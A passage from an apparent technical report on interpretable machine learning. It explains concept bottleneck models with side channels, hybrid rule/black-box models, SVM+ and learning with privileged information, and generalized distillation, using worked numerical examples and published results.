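The simplest side channel adds one number to each class's total. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe the hybrid post-hoc concept bottleneck model in this way. ("Post-hoc" means that people can build the bottleneck on a network they have already trained.) For each class,

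total = w · c + r(x),

where c is the list of concept scores, w is the class's list of weights, and r(x), the residual, is a number that a network computes from the photograph x without going through the concepts.

Suppose the concepts contribute 3.1 to "hawk" and 2.8 to "falcon", and the residual adds −0.2 and +0.6. The totals are 2.9 and 3.4, so the model answers "falcon". The concepts alone put "hawk" ahead by 0.3, and a reader can check the concept scores and weights behind that lead. The residual shifts the result by 0.8 towards "falcon", but nobody can say what in the photograph produced that shift.

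In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tested a model with the same structure. Its linear classifier takes the concept scores together with a block of unnamed numbers, and the weighted sum of the unnamed numbers acts as r(x). One task used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They combined eight yes/no attributes of a face into 256 classes but deliberately supplied only six of the attributes as concepts, so a model that knew all six perfectly would still have to choose among four classes. Accuracy was 25.1% with concept scores alone and 30.2% with the unnamed numbers added. But correcting the concepts by hand had little effect on the accuracy of the model with the unnamed numbers.

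### A vector for each concept

The concept embedding model, which is the main proposal of the 2022 paper, replaces each concept's single score with a list of numbers. A network first turns the photograph into internal numbers h. For each concept i, two small layers turn h into two vectors, c⁺ᵢ for "present" and c⁻ᵢ for "absent". Another layer reads both vectors and outputs pᵢ, the probability that the concept is present. The model then mixes the vectors,

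cᵢ = pᵢ c⁺ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) c⁻ᵢ,

and a linear layer predicts the class from all the mixed vectors placed end to end. With 112 bird concepts and 16 numbers in each vector, the linear layer reads 1,792 numbers. A person sees only the 112 probabilities.

To correct a concept, the user sets pᵢ to 1 or 0, which swaps in the whole "present" or "absent" vector. During training, the method replaces each pᵢ with the true label a quarter of the time, so that the classifier learns to respond to corrections.

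The two vectors depend on the photograph as well as the concept. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, a hawk and a parrot both have hooked beaks, and the model gives "hooked beak" a probability of 1 for both. The "present" vector is (2.0, 0.1) for the hawk's photograph and (0.3, 1.8) for the parrot's. A linear classifier can easily separate the two birds using these vectors, although the reader sees the same probability for both. Confirming that the beak is hooked doesn't change either bird's vector.

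Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared five models of similar capacity on photographs and on small artificial tasks.

| Accuracy (%) | No concepts | Yes/no concepts | Concept scores | Scores plus unnamed numbers | Vector per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 200 bird species | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA, 256 classes | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |
| XOR (artificial) | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
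| Dot (artificial) | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |

On the birds, accuracy dropped from 73.0% to 70.7%, but the 95% interval for the lower figure runs from 64% to 78%, so the drop is not evidence that unnamed numbers hurt accuracy. The vectors gained about 4 points over concept scores and also beat the network without concepts. But that network is a weak baseline, because Koh and colleagues' standard network had already reached 82.5% on the same birds.

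In the XOR task described earlier, the model must predict whether two attributes differ. Both attributes are on the list of concepts, so a small decision tree could solve the task with a readable rule. The vectors instead encode combinations of the two attributes in unnamed numbers, which hides that rule.

In the Dot task, the input describes two random arrows in a plane, and the class is "yes" if they point less than 90 degrees apart. The two concepts record only which side of a fixed line each arrow falls on. Because the data are artificial, simple geometry gives B and F, which published comparisons usually lack. The best possible rule on the two true concepts is right 75% of the time, and the best weighted sum with a cut-off is right 62.5% of the time. The yes/no bottleneck is 49.6 points less accurate than the network without concepts. Of these points, 22.6 come from missing information,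 12.5 from the restriction to a weighted sum, and 14.5 from failing to find the best weighted sum.

A training method that kept the constraint could therefore recover at most 14.5 points. The concept embedding model recovered 49.1 points and exceeded the 75% ceiling because its vectors encode the arrows' directions, which neither concept specifies.

### The claim to go beyond the trade-off

The subtitle of the 2022 paper is *Beyond the Accuracy-Explainability Trade-Off*, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe their model as the first that need not compromise between accuracy, interpretable concepts and useful corrections. The part about corrections largely holds up. Correcting concepts raised the model's accuracy substantially on both photograph collections, while the model with a block of unnamed numbers barely responded. (On the birds, some bottlenecks with ordinary concept scores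 responded better still, as long as the corrections were right.)

The evidence on interpretability is much weaker. It rests on an alignment score, which measures whether photographs grouped by similar vectors for a concept also share the same label for that concept. On the birds, the score was 86.1 for the concept embedding model, 80.8 for the bottleneck with concept scores, and 82.1 for the network trained without concept labels. By this measure, an ordinary black box is more interpretable than a concept bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest this is because many attributes occur mainly in particular species, so a network that groups photographs by species also groups them by attribute. The same could be true of their own model, whose vectors for a single concept cluster by species.

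Two more of their results suggest that the vectors carry a lot of information that the named concepts don't cover. When they trained the model with only 28 of the 112 bird concepts, its accuracy was 76.8%, about a third of a percentage point lower than with all 112. If accuracy depended mainly on the named concepts, removing three quarters of them should have lowered it much more, as it did for the bottlenecks without vectors. The model also tolerated a few deliberately wrong corrections, probably because even the wrong vector carries some information about the species. This helps when a user makes a mistake, but it also means that the answer doesn't depend much on the statement the user changed. The later audit of bird models likewise found species information in the vectors that was missing from the scores.

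### Measuring reliance on the side channel

Debot and Marra put all of these models into one formula. Let c be the concepts, z whatever travels through the side channel, and y the class. Then

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(z | x) p(y | c, z),

where the sum runs over all values of c and z. In the residual model, z is the residual. In a concept embedding model, z consists of the "present" and "absent" vectors.

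They then define a bottleneck mode, which replaces p(z | x) with a p(z) that is the same for every input, such as the average side-channel value over the training set. In this mode, the photograph can affect the answer only through the concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the ordinary mode and the bottleneck mode give the same answer. If the two modes give different answers for 60 photographs out of 1,000, the SIS is 94%.

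The score is an estimate, and it is fairly uncertain when the test set is small. In one example, Debot and Marra give a 95% interval of 58% to 62% for a score of 60% measured on 1,000 cases, but the inequality they use gives roughly 56% to 64%.

They separate this property from whether a person can follow the classifier's arithmetic. Following the arithmetic explains little when the inputs have no names, as with a linear probe. A classifier that uses unnamed numbers counts as relying on them even when they only repeat what the concepts contain, because a reader can't tell that they do.

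The definition has a consequence that bears directly on the claim to go beyond the trade-off. A side channel can turn a wrong answer into a right one only in cases where it changes the answer. So

accuracy in ordinary mode − accuracy in bottleneck mode ≤ 1 − SIS.

A model with an SIS of 94% can gain at most 6 percentage points of accuracy from its side channel. A model that beats every concepts-only model by 6 points must therefore rely on unnamed features for its answer in at least 6% of cases. A better design can keep this reliance close to the minimum, but can't eliminate it without losing the accuracy gain.

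Existing models are apparently far from the minimum. Debot and Marra tested five kinds, including the concept embedding model, on CelebA and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. To limit leakage, they rounded concept predictions to yes or no and kept the class labels from influencing the concepts. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digit task with classifiers flexible enough to add the digits from the concepts alone, without the side channel.

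### Penalising the reliance

Debot and Marra's remedy is to train the model to maximise

log p(y | c, x) + α log p(c | x) − β D,

where D measures how far the predicted class probabilities differ between the two modes. The first two terms reward correct classes and correct concepts. Raising β makes the model less dependent on the side channel, at some cost in accuracy.

In one comparison on CelebA, their linear residual model predicted three attributes, such as "young", from the remaining ones. The most accurate version trained with the penalty reached 84.75%, only slightly below the 84.94% of the most accurate version trained without it. For "young", the penalty moved the largest weights from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. Much of the original reliance on unnamed numbers was therefore avoidable. A stronger penalty would presumably lower accuracy further, and Debot and Marra's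 results on CelebA show accuracy falling as independence rises. Penalised models also responded more to corrected concepts. Two existing ways of encouraging a model to use its concepts, such as randomly switching off the side channel during training, raised the SIS less than the penalty did.

The results were starker on the digit task. Once the penalty applied, flexible classifiers reached high accuracy without the side channel, but they are neural networks, so nobody can follow how they combine the concepts. The linear classifiers were accurate only when they depended wholly on the side channel, and were very inaccurate when independent of it. This failure is partly due to the setup, in which the models give a separate yes/no answer for each possible sum. A linear classifier that instead picks the sum with the highest score can add two digits a and b exactly, by giving each candidate sum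 s the score 2s(a + b) − s². Debot and Marra did find a readable model, with rules taken from decision trees, that was nearly perfect on both accuracy and independence.

A high SIS can mislead when one class is common. Suppose a credit model uses only its side channel and predicts "will repay" for 90% of applicants. With the side channel held constant, it predicts "will repay" for everyone. The two modes agree on 90% of applicants even though the concepts contributed nothing. Reporting both modes' accuracy for each class alongside the SIS would reveal this.

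### Rules for some cases and a black box for the rest

Hybrid models divide the cases instead of the features. Let Ω be the set of cases that a readable model h_s handles, and let h_c be an opaque model. The hybrid's answer is

f(x) = h_s(x) if x is in Ω, and h_c(x) otherwise.

Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, define such a model's transparency as the share of cases in Ω. A hybrid with 80% transparency still breaks a transparency constraint for the other 20% of cases. In the version with rules, a person can read every rule, see which cases it covers and know exactly why each covered case got its answer. For the remaining cases, a person learns only that no rule applied.

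In an invented example, an opaque model and a set of rules each classify the same 1,000 cases.

| Type of case | Number | Opaque model correct | Rules correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 582 | 582 |
| Intermediate | 250 | 210 | 200 |
| Hard | 150 | 108 | 78 |

The opaque model alone is right 90% of the time and the rules alone 86%, so using only the rules lowers accuracy by 4 points. If the rules are used only for the clear cases, they cover 60% of all cases and overall accuracy stays at 90%. If they are also used for the intermediate cases, they cover 85% and accuracy is 89%. The remaining 150 cases account for 3 of the 4 points lost.

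The share of cases decided by rules can overstate how interpretable the hybrid is, because the rules handle the easy cases. When the rules decide 60% of cases, the hybrid makes 100 errors, 18 from the rules and 82 from the opaque model. An inspector could read the reasons for most of the decisions but for only 18 of the errors.

Wang and Lin built hybrid models for several tabular datasets. The two hybrids below used short rules, and the last column shows the best decision tree or rule-based model that handled every case by itself.

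| Task | Opaque model alone (%) | Hybrid (%) | Share decided by rules (%) | Readable model alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, census data | 85.6 | 85.0 | 71.6 | 85.0 |
| Juvenile delinquency, survey data | 90.4 | 90.6 | 80.0 | 88.6 |

On the census data, the hybrid was no more accurate than an ordinary decision tree, but it had the advantage that its readable part had only two rules. On the survey data, the hybrid beat the readable models by 2 points. It classified about two more people correctly than the opaque model in a test set of roughly 800.

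On two other tabular datasets, accuracy fell steadily as the rules handled more cases. On one of them, which was about whether drivers would accept a coupon, the best opaque model scored 77.4% and the best readable tree 67.8%. That gap is unusually large for tabular data, although Wang and Lin didn't try an explainable boosting machine.

In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) addressed a practical problem with this approach. Earlier methods penalized each case sent to the black box and searched for good rules partly at random. Repeated runs with the same settings could give very different shares, and in one case the share jumped from 0 to about 50% at a particular penalty. Ferry and colleagues' method instead lets the user set a minimum share, then searches for the best rule list that satisfies it.

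Their method can fit the rules around an existing black box, and the rules can then correct some of its known errors. It can also learn the rules first, then train the black box with extra weight on the cases the rules don't decide. On two census tables, the rules could decide about 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy relative to the black box alone. One hybrid predicted employment with an overall accuracy of 73.7%. Its four rules, such as "older and female: not employed", decided 73.0% of cases.

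On the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, a hybrid model was slightly more accurate than its black box, a random forest, was alone. Three rules about age and prior crimes classified 42.7% of cases, and the hybrid's overall accuracy was 68.1%. As in the earlier cases where interpretable models were more accurate, the likely reason is that simple rules overfit less.

Wang and Lin say their method isn't suited to raw images, because its rules need inputs that already have meaning. A hybrid for photographs would have to apply its rules to concept scores, so any leakage in those scores would carry over to the rules.

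### Where a partial explanation is enough

The strongest argument for hybrid models is that they could make certification and maintenance easier. Ferry and colleagues suggest that a reviewer could certify the rules once for the region they cover, while a committee of experts checks the opaque decisions as they arise. If the rules decide 70% of cases, the committee reviews 300 of every 1,000. This works best when the organisation has the resources to check those cases and wants to catch errors rather than give every person a reason.

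This approach works less well for credit, because which cases the rules cover matters as much as how many. Both rules in Wang and Lin's census hybrid predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income comes from the black box. If a lender's rules covered only the clear approvals, every refusal would come from the black box, and American law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusals. Rules that covered all the refusals would suit the lender far better, even if they covered a much smaller share of cases.

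Side-channel models can support a similar division of labour. A hospital could compute both the ordinary answer and the bottleneck answer for each scan. When they agree, the named concepts are enough to produce the answer, and a doctor can check them. When they differ, unnamed features have changed the result, and the hospital can send the scan to a specialist. This use requires concept scores that mean what their names say, a bottleneck mode that is reasonably accurate by itself, and someone with time to review the disagreements. If the model must decide every case alone and fully explain each decision, it cannot use a side channel, and any further gain in accuracy must come from using the deep features only during training.

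## SVM+, which uses deep features to grade training examples

Deep features can affect training without becoming inputs to the deployed model. SVM+, for example, uses them to estimate how well the final rule should fit each training example. It extends the support vector machine (SVM), a standard type of classifier. Vladimir Vapnik introduced SVM+ in 2006, and *A new learning paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) presented it as part of a general framework for learning from privileged information.

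### Margin and slack

An SVM computes a score f(x) = w · x + b from the features x. The two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the sign of the score is the answer. Training demands more than the right sign. Each score should be at least 1 on the correct side of zero, so that y f(x) ≥ 1. The zone between scores of −1 and 1 is the margin, and a smaller w makes it wider. When an example falls short of the requirement, its slack ξ records by how much. The SVM minimises

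½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training example i.

The constant C sets the penalty for slack. An example with zero slack meets the margin requirement. A slack between 0 and 1 means the example is classified correctly but its score lies inside the margin, and a slack above 1 means it is misclassified.

An ordinary SVM has to find a separate slack for each example. SVM+ makes slack a linear function of the privileged features x*:

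ξᵢ = w* · x*ᵢ + b*.

It then minimises

½(‖w‖² + γ‖w*‖²) + C Σ (w* · x*ᵢ + b*)

subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w* · x*ᵢ + b*) and w* · x*ᵢ + b* ≥ 0.

The constant γ penalises slack functions that vary steeply with x*. Training finds w, b, w* and b* together, but the deployed model uses only w and b.

For the present problem, x would hold the interpretable features and x* the embedding. In the earlier hospital example, x might be a ten-item checklist and x* the embedding of a past patient's scan. The deployed rule would be a weighted sum of the ten items, so it would meet a transparency constraint as well as any other linear model does. (SVMs also come in nonlinear "kernel" versions, which base the score on similarities to training examples. Those would fail the constraint even with named inputs.)

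### Why slack could speed up learning

Vapnik's argument starts from an imaginary learner that gets each training example's slack under the best rule of the permitted form from an oracle. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, 2014) explains the benefit by counting unknowns. With N examples and d features, an ordinary SVM has N + d + 1 unknowns, while the learner with the oracle has only d + 1. The oracle learner's error approaches that of the best rule at a rate of order 1/N, compared with 1/√N for an ordinary SVM. Ignoring constants, it would need 100 examples instead of 10,000 to get within one percentage point of the best rule.

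A simpler case shows where such a difference can come from. If the best rule makes no mistakes, a learner can reject a candidate rule as soon as it makes one, and a candidate that errs 2% of the time will typically do so within about 50 examples. If the best rule errs 20% of the time, one mistake isn't enough to reject a candidate, and the learner has to compare error rates. With 50 examples, the standard error of an estimated rate near 20% is almost 6 points, and it takes 400 examples to bring it down to 2. Correct slacks specify how badly the best rule does on each example, so the learner can again reject a candidate on a single example if the candidate does worse there than the best rule.

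Both rates describe how quickly a learner approaches the same best rule. In the earlier notation, correct slacks can reduce F − C but can't raise F.

No real embedding supplies exact slacks, so SVM+ has to estimate them. *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) gives conditions on the privileged features under which a related method learns much faster, but an embedding may not meet them. One problem is the embedding's size. With 200 training examples and a 2,048-number embedding, SVM+ replaces 200 free slacks with a function that has 2,049 parameters, which is generally enough to reproduce any 200 slacks. Only the γ penalty then keeps the function from fitting noise. Sharmanska and colleagues found that even on smaller problems, these methods need a very thorough search for good values of the constants.

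### Two photographs with the same checklist

Suppose a classifier must distinguish hawks (+1) from parrots (−1) using a short checklist. Two training photographs have identical entries, including a hooked beak, but one shows a hawk and the other a parrot. Any rule based on the checklist gives both the same score f. For scores between −1 and 1, the hawk's slack is 1 − f and the parrot's is 1 + f, so the total is 2 whatever the score. In an ordinary SVM, the pair therefore doesn't affect where in that range the score falls.

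Suppose one number in the embedding responds to bright green plumage, and SVM+ has learned the slack function 0.2 + 1.6x* from the other training photographs.

| | Hawk | Parrot |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist entries | the same | the same |
| Embedding number x* | 0 | 1 |
| Slack, 0.2 + 1.6x* | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Requirement on the shared score f | f ≥ 0.8 | f ≤ 0.8 |

The pair now fixes the score at 0.8, so the rule outputs "hawk" for this checklist. It still misclassifies the parrot, as would any rule that classifies the hawk correctly. In practice, SVM+ fits the slack function and the rule at the same time, so a pair like this would influence the score but not determine it alone.

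The two birds have different slacks because they have different labels. Under any given rule, an example's slack depends only on its checklist and label, so two parrots with the same checklist have the same slack however different they look. The embedding can only make the slacks under the best rule easier to estimate from a small sample.

### Margin transfer

Sharmanska and colleagues proposed a simpler method, margin transfer, which needs only standard SVM software. It trains an ordinary SVM f* on the privileged features and computes each training example's margin, ρᵢ = yᵢ f*(x*ᵢ). The margin is large for easy examples and negative for those f* misclassifies. The method raises any margin below 0.1 to 0.1, then trains the deployed SVM on the ordinary features, with ρᵢ replacing the usual 1 in each example's margin constraint.

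If the hawk's margin is 2.5 and the method raises the parrot's from −0.5 to 0.1, their slacks add up to the same total for any score they share between −0.1 and 2.5. That range was previously −1 to 1, so the pair now pushes the classifier towards "hawk".

A good embedding would probably separate the two birds easily, though. If both had a margin of 2, the range would be −2 to 2, and the pair would favour neither answer. Margin transfer relies on the same examples being easy in both sets of features. This is a serious weakness when the privileged features are deep, because a very discriminative embedding makes almost every example easy, including those that are hard to classify with the checklist. SVM+ is less exposed to this problem because it fits the slacks to the checklist rule's errors and, as Sharmanska and colleagues point out, doesn't depend on how well the privileged features classify.

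### The early experiments

The early tests of SVM+ included protein classification and telling handwritten 5s from 8s. In the digit test, each input was an image reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, and the privileged information came from verbal descriptions of the training digits. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, repeated the digit test over 100 runs and obtained error rates similar to the original ones for both SVM and SVM+. They also describe the original set-up as idealised, because the validation set was so large that the constants chosen were close to optimal. Someone with only 100 labelled digits couldn't tune a model that well.

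Sharmanska and colleagues applied the framework to photographs. In their main test, they took ten kinds of animal and trained a separate classifier for each of the 45 pairs, using 100 training photographs of each kind. The input was 2,000 counts of small visual patterns. The privileged information was 85 attributes, such as colour and body parts, which another model had predicted from the photographs.

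Margin transfer beat the ordinary SVM on 32 of the 45 pairs, and SVM+ did so on 27. The average gains over all 45 pairs were small, at 0.35 percentage points for margin transfer and 0.08 for SVM+. An SVM that used the attributes directly was 5.5 points more accurate than the one that used image features, so margin transfer closed about 6% of that gap and SVM+ about 1%. The best result was for hippopotamus against rat, where margin transfer raised accuracy from 77.8% to 79.7%. It lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 86.4% for giant panda against Persian cat.

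They also trained classifiers that choose among all the classes in a dataset.

| Accuracy (%) | Privileged information | SVM on image features | Margin transfer | SVM+ | SVM on privileged information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 animals | 85 attributes | 45.41 | 46.44 | 42.07 | 56.18 |
| 17 snakes | image features from a box around the snake | 30.41 | 31.61 | 31.09 | 31.84 |
| 6 sports balls | image features from a box around the ball | 51.78 | 51.65 | 52.75 | 49.47 |
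| 3 groups of photographs from Israel | short captions | 60.16 | 60.65 | 60.14 | 76.37 |
| 4 kinds of accessory | product descriptions | 76.45 | 76.48 | 72.68 | 97.00 |

On the animals, margin transfer recovered about a tenth of the difference, while SVM+ did worse than using no privileged information. The last two rows are the most relevant to deep features. Text separated the accessories almost perfectly, yet neither method gained anything meaningful from it. Sharmanska and colleagues explain this with a hypothetical case in which the privileged information is the labels themselves. Classifying the examples would then be trivial, but they would all look equally easy, so there would be no differences in difficulty to transfer.

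One of the largest gains from SVM+ came with privileged features that classified worse than the ordinary ones. In a test of distinguishing rugby balls from the other balls, SVM+ raised accuracy from 76.1% to 82.9%, although an SVM on the privileged box features scored 71.1%. Sharmanska and colleagues suspect that SVM+ works best when both sets of features are of the same kind.

People also graded examples by sorting photographs of eight of the animals from easiest to hardest. They tended to put clear, central animals first and hidden or small ones last. Using these rankings as margins improved accuracy by only about 0.1 points on average over 28 pairs.

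*Learning to Rank Using Privileged Information*, an earlier paper by Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, describes rank transfer, a method that grades pairs of examples instead of single ones. It requires the scores of two examples from opposite classes to differ by as much as they do under a model of the privileged features, and it drops pairs that this model ranks in the wrong order. With 100 photographs per animal, each pair of animals gives 10,000 pairs of photographs. Rank transfer improved average precision, a measure of ranking quality, on 34 of the 45 animal pairs. The largest gain was about 2 points, for hippopotamus against seal.

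### Which features were privileged

In these image experiments, the deployed classifier used thousands of unnamed visual features, and the privileged information was usually something people could read, such as attributes or captions. This report concerns the reverse case, where the classifier uses interpretable features and the privileged information is an embedding. None of the experiments described here tests that case.

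*In the era of deep convolutional features* (Sharmanska and Quadrianto) later replaced the older visual features with deep ones but kept attributes as the privileged information. Attributes no longer helped a classifier decide whether an object was present in a photograph, but they did help with the vaguer task of judging how easy an object is to spot. This suggests that readable information adds little when the input is already strong, but leaves open whether a strong embedding can help a weak, readable input.

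SVM+ would probably help less with a ten-item checklist and 200 patients, which gives about 20 patients per weight. With that much data, an ordinary SVM should already get close to the best weighted sum of the ten items, leaving little for SVM+ to recover. The animal classifiers had to learn 2,000 weights from 200 photographs, so their error from limited data must have been large. The method looks more promising for a long list of named features and few labelled cases, such as 112 bird attributes and about 30 photographs per species.

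Security research offers a closer parallel, because its privileged features are often richer than the ordinary ones. In *Detection under Privileged Information*, Celik, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) studied systems that must detect attacks from data available at the time but can also train on evidence collected afterwards. They compared three approaches, including SVM+ and distillation. The best results reduced the error rate by 7.7% for one type of botnet, 8.6% for malware traffic, 7.3% for classifying malware and 16.9% for face recognition. These reductions are relative, so 8.6% would take an error rate of 10% to about 9.1%. Celik and colleagues also warn that careless use of privileged information can make detection worse.

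### Replacing the embedding with a list of weights

Lapin and colleagues proved that a weighted SVM can reproduce any SVM+ solution. A weighted SVM replaces C Σ ξᵢ with Σ cᵢ ξᵢ, so each training example has its own weight, cᵢ, on its slack, ξᵢ. The weights that reproduce an SVM+ solution are cᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢ, where αᵢ and βᵢ are numbers that an SVM+ solver computes for each example. αᵢ measures how strongly the margin requirement constrains the solution, and βᵢ measures how strongly the requirement that slack can't be negative does. With these weights, the weighted SVM finds the same w, and the same b except where several values are equally good.

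In an ordinary SVM, αᵢ + βᵢ equals C for every training example, whereas in SVM+ the sum can vary between examples as long as it averages C. The embedding therefore affects the deployed rule only by redistributing a fixed total weight among the training examples.

This makes SVM+ easier to audit than the size of the embeddings suggests. If the hospital trained on 500 patients, their embeddings would contain about a million numbers, but 500 weights, one per patient, would summarise everything the embeddings contributed. A doctor could check whether the patients with the largest weights deserve the extra influence.

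Weights from a source other than SVM+ might also work. Lapin and colleagues asked three people to give each of the 100 training digits one of five labels. They converted the labels to scores from −1 to 1, used each digit's average score to estimate how likely it was to be a 5 or an 8, and turned these estimates into weights. The weights helped with small training samples but less with larger ones. When the researchers enlarged the training set by shifting each digit one pixel in eight directions, an SVM with the human weights did at least as well as an ordinary SVM throughout and came fairly close to SVM+. A confidence score for each example may therefore provide much of the benefit of a long list of privileged features.

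The converse of the theorem is false, because SVM+ cannot produce some weighted solutions. An example's loss is its shortfall from the margin requirement. In any SVM+ solution, the average loss weighted by cᵢ is at least as large as the unweighted average, so on balance SVM+ puts more weight on examples that the rule fits badly. This is hard to reconcile with Sharmanska and colleagues' description of SVM+ as concentrating on easy examples. In their illustration, an example with a slack of 10 has to satisfy only y f(x) ≥ −9 and so hardly constrains the rule. That is correct when an oracle fixes the slacks in advance, but SVM+ has to fit the slacks as well. The theorem seems the better guide because it describes the rule that SVM+ ends up with.

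The difference matters to anyone who hopes to use an embedding to find mislabelled examples and ignore them in training. Lapin and colleagues give an example with one feature and three training points.

| Feature x | Label | Weight | Score, 3 − 2x | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | 2 | −3 | 4 |

With these weights, the weighted SVM finds the rule 3 − 2x, which treats the third point as an exception. The weighted average loss is (2 × 4) / 12 = 0.67, below the plain average of 4 / 3 = 1.33. SVM+ therefore can't find this rule, whatever privileged features it receives. Someone who trusts an embedding to reveal labelling errors would do better to compute weights directly from it.

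### Knowledge transfer

Another approach, which Vapnik and Izmailov introduced in 2015, estimates the privileged features that new cases lack. *Learning Using Privileged Information* distinguishes this mechanism from the one in SVM+. The learner fits a regression for each privileged feature, predicting it from the ordinary features, and then trains a classifier on the ordinary features together with the predictions. For a new case, the same regressions supply the predictions that the classifier needs.

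Gauraha and Boström (2023), in *Investigating the Contribution of Privileged Information in Knowledge Transfer LUPI*, tested this on public tables with linear regressions and a linear SVM. Their privileged features were ordinary columns, not deep features. For each classification table, they made the five columns that mattered most to a model of the whole table available only in training. The recovered shares below use the model with all columns as the unrestricted reference.

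| AUC | Ordinary columns | Ordinary and predicted columns | All columns | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam e-mail | 0.869 | 0.871 | 0.899 | 0.07 |
| Breast cancer | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0 |
| Phishing websites | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.926 | 0 |
| Australian credit applications | 0.754 | 0.782 | 0.884 | 0.22 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.757 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.24 |

The phishing table had by far the largest gap, and the method closed none of it, presumably because the remaining columns contained too little information about the missing ones. On three tables with numerical outcomes, the method closed almost none of the gap in prediction error for wine, about a quarter for building energy efficiency, and 88% for concrete strength.

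The method worked better with more training data, at least on the spam table. With 100 examples, the predicted columns lowered AUC from 0.833 to 0.766. With 2,000, they raised it from 0.908 to 0.921, about half of the gain from using the full table, which reached 0.933. This fits poorly with the idea that privileged information helps most when data are scarce, although the regressions also need data. The figures are also noisy. The ordinary SVM's AUC fell from 0.833 with 100 examples to 0.780 with 500, although more data shouldn't lower it.

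### Whether a predicted embedding number is readable

If the privileged features were an embedding, the classifier would receive inputs such as "predicted number 417". This sounds like a violation of the transparency constraint, but with linear regressions the anonymous inputs disappear. Suppose the regression for number 417 is

0.5 × age + 2 × smoker − 10,

and the classifier's score is

0.1 × age + 1 × smoker + 0.4 × (predicted number 417) − 3.

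Substituting the regression into the score gives

0.3 × age + 1.8 × smoker − 7.

The deployed model is a weighted sum of age and smoking, so its readers don't need to know about number 417. The same substitution works for all 2,048 numbers at once. It also applies to Gauraha and Boström's models, since all their regressions and classifiers were linear.

But then the method can't produce any rule that a linear SVM on the ordinary features couldn't. It can only change which rule training selects, through the penalty on large weights. In the example, the regression combines age and smoking in the proportions 0.5 to 2. Weights in these proportions normally incur a penalty proportional to 0.5² + 2² = 4.25. With number 417 as an extra input, the classifier can put most of the weight there, and the penalty falls by 81%. Training therefore favours combinations of named features that predict the embedding,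 which is sensible if those combinations also predict the class. Because the method adds no new rules, the concrete model's recovery of 88% of the gap also means that an equally good weighted sum of the ordinary columns already existed and ordinary training had failed to find it.

Unlike a linear regression, a large set of decision trees that predicts number 417 from age and smoking can't be simplified into two weights, so the model breaks the constraint on form. This is a milder failure than a side channel, because the trees' only inputs are the named features and the model still can't use information missing from them. A small tree or a single curve for each named feature might be acceptable, since a reader could recompute the number even without having a word for it. Any gain in accuracy might then come entirely from the curves and trees rather than the embedding. Testing this would require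 comparing the model with one of the same form, such as an explainable boosting machine, trained on the named features alone.

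## Image classification with a linear probe as teacher

Knowledge transfer requires the learner to predict the privileged features, which can be harder than the original task. Deciding whether the tissue in a biopsy image is cancerous, for example, is probably easier than predicting an oncologist's whole report on it. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015) use this example in *Unifying distillation and privileged information* to argue for transferring less information. In their method, generalized distillation, a teacher learns from the privileged features, and the student receives only the teacher's class probabilities.

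### Generalized distillation

The method has three steps.

1. Train a teacher f* on the privileged features x* and the true labels y.
2. For each training example, compute a soft label s = softmax(f*(x*) / T). Softmax turns class scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. T is the temperature.
3. Train the student f on the ordinary features x to minimise the average of (1 − λ) ℓ(y, softmax(f(x))) + λ ℓ(s, softmax(f(x))).

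Here ℓ(p, q) = −Σ pₖ log qₖ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's probabilities q match the target p. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student imitates the teacher instead of fitting the true labels.

A higher temperature makes the teacher's probabilities more even. Suppose the teacher scores a photograph of a robin as below.

| Class | Teacher's score | Probability, T = 1 | Probability, T = 2 | Blended label, T = 2 and λ = 0.5 |
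|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 83.3% |
| Finch | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% |
| Pedestal | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 4.5% |

The last column is halfway between the true label (100% robin) and the soft label. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so minimising the mixed loss is the same as training on the blended label alone. The teacher therefore changes only the labels in the student's training data. The embedding influences the student only through one set of probabilities per training example, much as it acts only through one weight per example in SVM+.

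The student can be a checklist, a small tree or an explainable boosting machine. The deployed student meets a transparency constraint whenever other models of that form would, and it has the same maximum accuracy as they do.

Generalized distillation includes two older methods as special cases. It is ordinary distillation when the teacher and student use the same features and the student is much simpler, and Vapnik's setting when the teacher has richer features and is the simpler model. A linear probe teaching a ten-item checklist fits neither description well, because the probe has richer features but also far more weights. Lopez-Paz and colleagues' argument for faster learning requires a teacher that can learn from few examples and a student that can imitate it closely. They assume the faster rate rather than prove it, and a checklist that lacks the deciding clue can't imitate the teacher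 closely.

### The early simulations

Lopez-Paz and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with 50 features and 200 training examples. The models were logistic regressions, with T = λ = 1, so the student learned from the teacher's probabilities alone. They averaged the accuracies over 100 repetitions.

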